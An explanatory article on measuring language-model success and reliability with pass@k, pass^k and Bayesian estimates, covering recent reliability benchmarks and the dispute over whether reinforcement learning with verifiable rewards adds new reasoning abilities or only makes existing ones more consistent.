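If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 = 0.917, and pass^2 is C(3, 2)/C(10, 2) = 3/45 = 0.067.

These estimates are right on average because any k attempts picked without looking at the results are a fair sample. Each possible draw contains a success with probability exactly pass@k, so averaging over all the draws also gives pass@k on average.

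An example with two attempts shows how the naive formula underestimates pass@2 on average. Let p be 0.5, so that the true pass@2 is 0.75. The two attempts produce no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The naive formula scores these outcomes 0, 0.75 and 1, which averages 0.625, while the counting formula scores them 0, 1 and 1, which averages the true value of 0.75.

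An estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong in a particular case. With three successes in ten, the counting formula puts pass@8 at 100%, because any eight of the ten attempts include at least one success. It puts pass^4 at zero, because there aren't four successes to draw. If p were 0.3, the true values would be 94% and 0.8%. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, warn that estimates of pass@k are especially erratic when k is close to the number of attempts, so it is better to make many more attempts than k.

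Chen and colleagues introduced the counting formula for pass@k in their 2021 paper on Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs. At-least-once scoring suits short programs because attempts take little compute and a test suite can pick out one that works. The same paper found that the best sampling temperature depends on k, the number of attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, which requires every attempt to succeed, in 2024 with τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers by changing database records, for instance to issue a refund or cancel a booking. Every-time scoring suits this work because a company can't issue five different refunds and keep the correct one, and the next customer with the same problem should get the same treatment.

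The counting formula gives meaningless scores if n counts anything other than separate attempts. Jiang and colleagues describe evaluators who count each test in a test suite as an attempt. Suppose an agent writes one program, which passes four of its ten tests. With n = 10 and c = 4, the formula gives a pass@5 of 0.976, though the agent made only one attempt and it failed. If the program had passed two of five tests, pass@5 would be 1.

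In simulated data, this mistake turned true scores between 0 and 0.12 into scores of about 0.96 to 0.98. The simulation shows how large the error can get but doesn't measure how common it is. Jiang and colleagues call their corrected score "reliability@k", an unfortunate name because the score still measures how likely an agent is to succeed at least once in k runs. An agent that fails seven of eight runs gets 0.625 at k = 5.

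### Two models that score 30%

Two models with the same pass rate can get very different pass@k and pass^k scores. On a test of 100 questions, Model A always solves the same 30 and never solves the other 70, while Model B has a 30% chance of solving each question on any attempt.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | 30% |
| pass@2 | 30% | 51% |
| pass@10 | 30% | 97% |
| pass^2 | 30% | 9% |
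| pass^10 | 30% | 0.0006% |

Both models have the same pass rate because it depends only on the sum of the success probabilities, which is 30 for each. The models differ on a second run, when only about nine of Model B's 30 or so successes repeat successes from the first run.

Two attempts per question are enough to measure the difference. The gap between pass@1 and pass^2 is the average of p − p², or p(1 − p), which is the within-question variance in the identity that Wang uses. The gap is 0 for Model A and 0.21 for Model B.

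Real models usually fall between these extremes. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a hypothetical financial company that releases an agent for handling refunds after measuring its pass@1 at 0.72. If the agent is as erratic as Model B, its pass^5 is 0.72^5, or 19%. If it is as predictable as Model A, its pass^5 is 72%. The pass@1 score is compatible with any pass^5 from 19% to 72%.

Which model is better depends on whether a checker is available to pick out correct answers. With one, Model B solves 97 of the 100 questions in ten attempts, while Model A solves the same 30 however many attempts it gets. Without a checker, Model A is more useful to anyone who can learn which 30 questions it solves.

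Model B's 97% does not by itself show that it can solve nearly everything, because the chance baseline, the score from random guessing, also rises with k. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a program that guesses at random has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of 94%, so Model B would be only slightly better than a guesser. An evaluator who reports pass@10 therefore has to compare it with guessing ten times. If the questions ask for original proofs, the chance baseline is close to zero and the same 97% is impressive.

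### What three successes in ten can support

Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval for p of about 7% to 65%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value at least 95% of the time. The result practically rules out a model that succeeds 90% of the time, which would do this badly in about one in 110,000 sets of ten attempts, but not one that succeeds half the time, which would get three or fewer right in 17% of sets. It also shows that p is above zero, as long as the scoring was correct, though lucky guesses alone could put p above zero.

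This uncertainty carries over to the other measures. If p lies between 7% and 65%, pass@5 lies between 29% and 99%, and pass^2 lies between 0.4% and 43%. The estimate of 0.917 for pass@5 therefore looks much more precise than it is.

A pass rate averaged over a whole benchmark is much more precise than the pass rate measured on one question, because the errors on individual questions partly cancel. If Model B makes ten attempts at each of the 100 questions, its measured average will usually be within three points of 30%, even though ten attempts reveal little about any one question.

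If a model fails all K attempts, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its success probability is below about 3/K. A model with success probability p fails K times in a row with probability (1 − p)^K. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/K), which is close to 3/K when K is large. For 100 failures the limit is about 3%. For ten failures it is 26%, and the 3/K approximation gives a slightly cautious 30%.

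Each of the 33 models that failed Wunderlich's car-wash question ten times out of ten could therefore have a success probability as high as 26%. That limit applies to each model taken alone, and the group as a whole must be worse. A model with p = 0.26 fails ten times in a row only about 5% of the time, so if many such models had taken the test, most would have succeeded at least once.

The rule also applies to runs of successes. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same question correctly ten times out of ten, but its failure rate on that question could still be as high as 26%. To show that a model fails less than once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

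### Starting from a prior

Hariri and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, which treats p as uncertain. The evaluator starts with a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each value of p before any attempts, and updates it with the results. Their default prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. With that prior, the best estimate of p after c successes in n attempts is (c + 1)/(n + 2).

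Three successes in ten attempts give an estimate of 4/12, or 33%, with a 95% chance that p lies between 11% and 61%. No successes in ten give 1/12, or 8%, with a 95% chance that p is below 24%. These ranges are close to the ordinary confidence intervals but easier to interpret, because the evaluator can say that, given the prior, p probably lies in the range. Strictly, a confidence interval doesn't justify that claim.

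The default prior is questionable for very hard questions because it treats a 90% chance of success as no less likely than a 1% chance. Few people would believe that about a model attempting a famous open problem. With ten attempts per question, the method gives Model A an 8% chance on each of the 70 questions it can never solve, and an overall score of 33% instead of 30%. Hariri and colleagues allow for better-informed priors, such as one built from an older version of the same model.

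This adjustment doesn't change the order of models, because a model's Bayesian score, (n × pass rate + 1)/(n + 2), rises with its pass rate. But the method adds a way to judge whether a lead is real. If two models like Model B have measured pass rates of 30% and 33%, each tested ten times on 100 questions, *Don't Pass@k* gives a formula that puts the chance that the order is right at about 91%, below the usual 95% threshold.

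Hariri and colleagues also argue that pass@k ranks models badly. Using 11 models and 80 attempts at each question in four sets of competition mathematics problems, they measured how many attempts a ranking needed to settle into its final order. On one set, the ranking settled after about 27 attempts on average with the Bayesian score and about 49 with pass@k. On two others, the pass@k ranking often never settled.

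The comparison favours the average because the target ranking was itself based on average score over all 80 attempts, which pass@k doesn't measure. Pass@k would rank Model B above Model A after any number of attempts, and that ranking is correct for someone who has a checker. The experiment is good evidence that pass@k over a few attempts is a noisy way to find the model with the best average, but weaker evidence against pass@k as a measure of what a model can solve with retries.

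### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind wrote 544 short prompts that most people can answer and used pass^k to score models on them (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). One prompt shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The researchers gave each of 18 models every prompt six times, without web search or code execution.

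The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. When every answer in a family had to be right, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on both measures, with 97.8% and 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got every answer right in 73.7% of families, and the weakest model did so in 18.6%.

Faisal says that a model must give 16 right answers to pass a family under the strict score, "family pass^4", because it makes four attempts at each of the family's four prompts. The name could suggest that only four right answers are needed, but the published scores rule that out. The five leading models were wrong on at most about 4% of single answers. If only four answers counted, those errors could fail at most about 4 × 4% = 16% of families, so all five models would have scored at least about 84%. Google's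 Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest of the five, scored 80.5%.

If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers all right with probability 0.97^16, or 61.4%. The leaders averaged 85.8%, so their errors must cluster in particular families. Calculating with four answers instead of 16 could make the errors look random, because 0.97^4 is 88.5%, close to the leaders' average.

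For GPT-6.2 Astra, we can estimate how tightly the errors clustered. It gave 3,264 answers, of which 2.2%, or about 72, were wrong. Scattered at random, these errors would have affected about 56 of the 136 families. If the researchers estimated pass^4 with the counting formula, a single error among the 24 answers to a family removes two-thirds of that family's credit, since C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) is 1/3. On that assumption, Astra could have lost only 7.6% of the total credit if all its errors fell in 11 to 15 families, where it got roughly a quarter of its answers wrong.

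This makes Astra look like Model A on about 90% of the families and like a much-improved Model B on the others. Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail such tasks because they lack the capability or because they don't use it consistently. The leaders' scores suggest inconsistency, since all five reached 100% on family pass@4, the at-least-once version of the measure. Even the weakest model reached at least 98.5%. These scores deserve some suspicion, however, because many of the answers are small numbers or common colours, and a model that makes several plausible guesses about the number of mugs will often hit the right one.

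The choice of questions also affected the results. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The failure also had to be "shocking", in the sense that it would seem absurd in such a capable system. Each prompt got 20 answers in all, so even one that every model answered correctly 97% of the time would have a 46% chance of producing an error and qualifying. Because the filter excluded prompts that the models never got wrong, the test contains more questions that models answer inconsistently than a random selection of easy ones would. The leading models are therefore probably more reliable on everyday questions than their scores suggest.

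If models inherit weaknesses from their predecessors, the filter would have put Google and Anthropic at a slight disadvantage, because each made two of the five older models and OpenAI made one. The top model's lead is also less certain than it looks, since a rough calculation based on 136 families puts the margin of error on Astra's score at four or five points in either direction.

Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original prompt correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' average. If errors were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would give 16 right answers in a row only 21% of the time. People's errors surely cluster too, so the true figure is probably higher, but the human average is no reason to expect a typical person to clear every family.

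Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the models' wrong answers to errors of visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, gives the main kinds as misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). The test has more prompts that include a picture (316) than prompts that are only text (228). Even allowing for that, the models were about twice as likely to answer wrongly when a prompt included a picture, or more than twice as likely if some of the remaining errors also involved pictures.

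More reasoning before the answer helped much less with images than with text and symbols. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, a limit on reasoning is a fair excuse for a failure only if raising the limit removes the failure, so the excuse is better for errors on text than for errors on images. More reasoning may not help a model that has misread which mugs are steaming, because it reasons from the wrong count.

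### Does reliability keep up with accuracy?

Humanity's First Exam covers only late 2026. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, testing 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The Princeton University group wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy, as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear plants. They divide reliability into four parts, with twelve measures in all.

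| Part of reliability | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is higher for successes than for failures |
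| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, such as charging a customer the wrong amount, and how serious the violations are |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is reported separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would get a good average.

The measure closest to pass^k is outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks. It is 1 for a task that an agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for a task it solves half the time. Model A would score 1 and Model B 0.16. Rabanser and colleagues estimate p from five runs per task, which slightly overstates the consistency of erratic agents, because five runs can look more alike than p would suggest. Model B would then score about 0.33 on average, rather than 0.16.

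The researchers tested the agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so much of the variation they saw came from sources other than random sampling.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model. *Key Findings*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard group's own summary, describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial across the board. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in different orders.

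Recent models did improve in some ways. Their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rates, and they break fewer rules. They also handle faulty tools well, although many still do worse when the instructions are merely reworded. Better calibration did not always help to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse than older ones at giving higher confidence to the tasks they went on to solve.

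Surprisingly, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. A simpler explanation is that outcome consistency rewards reliable failure. A model that never solves a task scores 1 on it. If its successor solves the task half the time, the score drops to 0, even though the newer model is better at the task. Part of the slow progress in consistency may therefore come from tasks that models used to fail every time and now solve some of the time. pass^k avoids this problem because it gives no credit for failing every time.

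The overall score also had limited room to rise, because most models were already near the maximum on two of the three measures of robustness. The finding that agents "can" solve many tasks they don't solve dependably is better supported than the comparison of the two trends. But it comes from only two benchmarks, one of them very small, with one agent setup for each, and it doesn't cover models released after mid-2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

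A model that is accurate enough is also reliable, because the chance of at least one error in k answers is never more than k times the average error rate. A model with a pass rate of 99.94% would therefore get 16 answers in a row right at least 99% of the time. At a pass rate of 97%, the same reasoning guarantees only 52%. Reliability then needs a separate measure, because the actual figure can fall anywhere between 52% and 97%, depending on how the model's errors cluster.

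### Tasks never solved and tasks solved sometimes

When a model loses 30 points on a test, it may lose some on tasks it never solves and some on tasks it solves only occasionally. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) separates the two in fault diagnosis, where a model has to identify the root cause of a problem. Two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, attempted each case three times. The paper calls the share of cases solved at least once *aptitude*, and the share solved in some runs but not all *unreliability*. Aptitude is the same as pass@3, and aptitude minus unreliability is pass^3.

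Moving from Luna to Sol raised aptitude by only 2 to 7 points but cut unreliability from 32–36% of cases to 7–8%. So the stronger model improved mostly by being more consistent on cases that the weaker one could already solve some of the time. At-least-once scores alone would have shown only the small gain in aptitude.

Changing the method can instead mainly affect how many cases are never solved. When a model had to name the cause in one step, without investigating, it missed 26% of cases in all three runs. Two agents that could investigate missed 14% to 16% in all three. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* contrasts this result with earlier work by Laban and colleagues, who found that splitting a task over several turns of conversation mostly made models less reliable and did less damage to their best results.

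Unreliability can also change which method looks better in a comparison. With Luna, one agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% on its three runs, and another scored between 66% and 71%. An evaluator who ran each agent once could have ranked either one higher.

Three runs are too few to establish that a model "never" solves a case. A case with a success probability of 0.2 produces three failures about half the time, and after three failures the 95% upper limit on the success probability is still 0.63. The model would therefore probably solve some of the "never" cases if given more attempts, so the study's figures for unreliability are likely to be too low. More runs would move cases from the "never" and "always" groups into the group in between, but could not move any back.

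The totals don't show where in a run things go wrong. To locate failures, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* sorts the steps of many recorded runs into a small number of states, such as "planning" or "reading a tool's output", and estimates how often an agent passes from each state to the next. These estimates give the chance of eventual success from each state. Suppose an agent opens with the right tool in 80% of runs, and succeeds in 90% of those runs but only 10% of the others. Its pass rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and of the 26 failures in every 100 runs, 18 come from runs that opened with the wrong tool. The paper tests the method on controlled recordings, where it predicted success rates to within about five percentage points, and leaves full recordings from benchmarks such as τ-bench for later work.

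## Correct answers that appear only in many samples

Three failed runs are weak evidence that a model can never solve a problem, so researchers who want to find out often give it hundreds or thousands of attempts. With that many attempts, models solve many problems that they nearly always get wrong. Whether a model "has" a capability that shows up once in 100 or 1,000 attempts became a pressing question in 2025, when researchers began to disagree about what the standard way of training models to reason does. Some think it gives models new abilities, while others think it only makes them more dependable at what they could already do occasionally.

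### Why more attempts keep solving more problems

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how coverage, another name for pass@k, grows with the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of issues from real software projects, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt score by any system at the time was 43%. Coverage often rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of attempts doubled.

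This steady growth is puzzling because the chance that k attempts at one problem all fail, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially. If every problem had p = 0.3, ten attempts would solve about 97% of them, and the next thousand could add only the remaining 3%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slow growth to the spread of p across problems. A problem is usually solved after roughly 1/p attempts, and a benchmark contains problems with very different values of p, many of them tiny.

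The table shows an invented test in which a quarter of the problems have each of four success probabilities.

| Attempts | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.005 | p = 0.0005 | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 14% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 39% | 5% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 39% | 85% |

Each column rises quickly and then levels off, but the columns rise at different numbers of attempts, so the score on the whole test gains 22 to 25 points with every tenfold increase in attempts. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) gives a general rule. If the density of problems near p is proportional to p^(a − 1) as p approaches zero, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−a) once k is large. With a = 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts cut the unsolved share to a tenth.

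Extra attempts solve some problems on which the model's chance of success per attempt was small all along, so rising coverage doesn't mean that the model is learning as it goes.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to each training problem and a checker marks them right or wrong. Training then makes the right ones more probable and the wrong ones less probable. A common version, GRPO, gives each solution a reward of 1 or 0, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. If one solution in eight is right, it scores +2.65 and the wrong ones score −0.38 each. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems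 that are too hard for it.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the same models before that training (the base models) on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, many of them in physics, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

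Training can raise a model's average success rate while lowering its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 samples. Suppose training raises the chance that a sample is correct from 0.1 to 0.9 on one problem and lowers it from 0.02 to zero on another. The average success rate rises from 6% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training does not create new reasoning abilities. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

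1. A problem is within a model's capability if the model solves it at least once in a large number of attempts, and outside it otherwise.
2. Given that many attempts, base models solve nearly every problem that their trained versions solve, and some others too.
3. Training therefore brought no new problems within the model's capability. It made the model more reliable on problems that were already there.

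The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that a model can solve a problem if it succeeds at least once in many attempts. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) defends this premise by pointing out that training can reinforce a correct solution only if the model happens to produce one, so coverage at large k shows which problems the model could learn to solve. But a model that could learn to solve a problem may not be able to solve it now, just as a gifted beginner may be a year away from playing a sonata.

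Some researchers rely on the premise with far fewer attempts. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) describes pass@k as a test of whether correct reasoning exists "anywhere within the model's output distribution", but reports results only up to k = 8. A model with a 31% chance of success on each attempt would still fail eight times in a row about 5% of the time.

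### Evidence that training only adds reliability

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct support. They found 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The wrong answers came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. They then had the model from before training try each problem 64 times with random sampling.

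| Attempts by the untrained model | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The untrained model solved all 29 problems, so none of these gains was a new ability by Yue and colleagues' standard. But these problems were not very hard for the model, which was already right on nearly one attempt in four. A new ability would be more likely to show up on harder problems.

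Du and colleagues also examined the internal features of a similar model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and found that much of the early gain came from better formatting. Their strict scoring counted an answer only if it was correct and in the expected format. When they strengthened a few internal features in the untrained model, mostly ones tied to formatting, its strict score rose from 5% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. A much longer training run did raise that accuracy, from 30% to 40.8%, so they accept that sustained training can improve reasoning too.

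*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about arithmetic. It attributes the improvement to changes in the model's final output, with no comparable change in how the model internally represents its reasoning errors.

### Gains and losses behind the averages

Yang asked whether the base models' lead at large k is real, since pass@k curves can cross by chance. Neighbouring points on a curve come from the same attempts, so an unlucky choice of problems can shift many of them together. Yang looked for statistical evidence that a trained model led at a small k and trailed at a larger one. Of nine published models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. It failed after a correction for the number of tests.

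Those tests were often too weak to show whether there was a crossover. For one pair of models, 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each gave only a 14% chance of confirming a crossover of the estimated size. Length limits also distorted the comparison, because a model that reaches the limit before answering scores zero. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, this happened to one base model in 30.6% of attempts and to its trained version, DeepScaleR, in 12.2%. There was no crossover at that limit, but there was a clear one on the same problems at 32,000 tokens.

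For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that DeepScaleR had not been trained on and gave each model 128 attempts at the higher limit. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model, and two with 7 billion did not. One of the smaller models was ProRL, from Liu and colleagues, who argue that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) contrasts their argument with Yue and colleagues' view. ProRL led its base model by 11.4 points with one attempt but trailed it by 2.1 points with 128.

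For each of the smaller models, the deficit came entirely from 33 problems that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never did. Training affected problems unevenly. The base model solved each of two problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On the problems they no longer solved, the trained models gave the same wrong answer more than half the time. For nine of the most persistent failures, Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, and it still reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

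Most of the other hard problems became easier, so it is misleading to say that training uniformly trades rare successes for common ones. A model can also gain on some problems while its total coverage falls. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) measures the change in coverage as the trained model's pass@256 minus the base model's, so gains on some problems offset losses on others.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable. Their explanation is that most training effort goes to problems that can't improve pass@256. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of success on each attempt is probably around 1/8, which already puts pass@256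 at practically 100%. Further training on that problem mainly narrows the range of solutions the model tries.

When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. This weakens the argument in *The Flexibility Trap*, because training had no correct solutions to reinforce. The model learned from penalties on its wrong answers, which left more probability for all other answers. GRPO's scores would all have been zero here, so Chen and colleagues used a reward of −1 for each wrong answer. The full method they built on this idea raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems out of 30, and on three larger tests it gained at most 0.4 points.

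It is also hard to tell whether any of these problems is newly solvable. If a model has a probability of p = 0.005 of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail 256 times in a row about 28% of the time. If it then solves the problem in the next 256 attempts, the model may not have changed.

### Agents and teachers

Agents can use the result of one step to choose the next, and repeated attempts at a question cannot replace this. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must search for the film, read the director's name and then search for that name. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't do this, however many attempts it makes.

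Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested 100 questions of this kind. The base agent solved 77 within 64 attempts of up to five rounds each, and the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. The trained agent gained five questions that the base agent had missed and lost one that the base agent had solved. The gains and losses were the same on questions that needed two independent searches. On pure mathematics, which was not part of the training, the trained agent gained three questions and lost three.

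Zhai and colleagues present this as proof that training expands what agents can do, but the counts are too small to prove it. If training made no difference and gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the pooled result is suggestive. But an agent that fails a question 64 times could still have a success probability of nearly 5%, so some of the "new" questions may be ones the agent could already solve occasionally before training.

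They also trained a third agent to imitate worked examples of the same 200 training questions, and it solved only 73 of the two-step questions. The agent trained by reinforcement learning missed one of those 73 but solved nine others. Yang found the reverse on mathematics problems. A model that learned from reference solutions stayed ahead of its base model for every number of attempts up to 4,096, while four models trained by reinforcement learning fell behind at around 200, though only one of those four crossovers met the full statistical standard. Neither training method reliably widens or narrows coverage.

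Cai and colleagues got larger gains by combining the two. They looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, gave it a stronger teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models and 10.3 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that coverage can grow, but it doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, who had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions extends coverage. In the same experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by half a point, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

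### Above zero, or above a margin?

Zhai and colleagues define an agent's *capability boundary* as the set of problems that it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Any problem with p above zero qualifies. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, so if it samples from all of them, its boundary includes every problem whose answer fits within its output limit. The same is true of UNIFORM, Harding and Sharadin's imaginary model that picks every token at random. By this definition, training could never expand an ordinary model's capabilities.

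In practice, evaluators often set the software to discard unlikely tokens. At each step, Yue and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. This makes some answers strictly impossible, but the definition still fails because a model's capabilities would then depend on the cut-off. Raising it to 99% would give the same model new capabilities.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random guessing would eventually produce any answer, but reply that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is feasible to run. This is a sensible reply, but it changes the definition of a capability. The model's chance of success on each attempt, p, must now be larger than roughly 1/k, where k is the number of attempts researchers can feasibly run.

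In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) leave an explicit margin between incapable and capable. They count a model as incapable of solving a problem if p, its chance of success in one attempt, is below about 0.023, and as capable if p is at least 0.125. The lower threshold is the highest plausible value of p after 128 straight failures. The upper threshold is 1/8, chosen so that eight attempts produce one success on average, though all eight still fail about a third of the time.

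Both numbers are arbitrary, since they come from the size of a sampling budget. Wang and colleagues' main example shows how much this matters. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or 0.0024. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7^5, or 0.168, and the model has crossed from "incapable" to "capable" without learning any new kind of step. They tested the idea by training models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems and then giving them problems of two to five operations. Success on the longer problems closely tracked the product of the success rates on the steps.

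Whether the five-step skill is new depends on how many attempts an evaluator samples before training. At p = 0.0024, the untrained model fails 128 attempts in a row 73% of the time, so an evaluator who sampled only 128 would usually report a new ability. An evaluator who sampled 1,000 would find at least one success 91% of the time and would usually report that training had made an old ability more reliable, even though the two evaluators would agree about everything the model does.

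Evaluators can avoid choosing one margin by reporting many. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries*, propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which p is at least τ. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this share over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) × Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

Every threshold has the same weight when k is 1, but thresholds below 0.003 get 95% of the weight when k is 1,000. Pass@1000 therefore almost entirely measures whether p is distinguishable from zero.

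The trained models no longer look narrower at higher thresholds. On five sets of mathematics problems that differed from the training problems, the base model solved 14.9% with p of at least 0.2 and 1.1% with p of at least 0.8. A model trained with GRPO solved 22.7% and 12.0% at the same thresholds. On one of the sets, the base model led at thresholds below 0.01, but the share it solved had fallen sharply once the threshold reached 0.025.

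Basing the minimum pass rate on a sampling budget is reasonable if the claim is about what someone can get out of a model. A model that answers correctly with probability 0.001 on each attempt has a 95% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 3,000 attempts. If a checker can identify that answer, it is fair to say that the model and checker together can solve the problem with that many attempts. A claim about the model alone needs a different justification, and the obvious one is a comparison with guessing.

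### How far guessing gets

The answer to every AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random is right with probability 0.001, so its pass@1000 is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. On a question with four options, four random guesses include the right answer with probability 1 − 0.75^4, or 68%. A guesser who gets as many attempts as there are options scores at least 63%, however many options there are. Pass@k has no penalty for wrong answers, unlike some examinations, which deduct marks for them to discourage guessing.

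Solving 80% of AIME problems at least once in 1,000 attempts is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. In an example from Dragoi and colleagues, the base model reached 100% after 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Someone guessing at random among those values would have a 97% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 100 attempts.

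Guessing may also favour base models, because they give more varied answers and so have more chances to hit the right one by luck. In Yang's controlled experiments, the base model produced an average of 18.2 different answers per problem, while the models trained with GRPO produced between 4.0 and 4.4.

Random guessing gets a three-digit answer right about once in 1,000 tries, but the same success rate is far above chance for a long program that has to pass a demanding set of tests. A model that writes such a program once in 1,000 samples still doesn't meet Harding and Sharadin's requirement of reliability, but an evaluator has reason to look for a prompt or a training method that makes the success repeatable.

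Yue and colleagues address the concern that correct answers may be lucky guesses by testing models on programming, where a guess almost never passes a full set of tests. Their base models overtook the trained ones in programming too. Yang found no statistically supported crossover in programming for DeepScaleR or ProRL, so this evidence against luck may not extend to other models.

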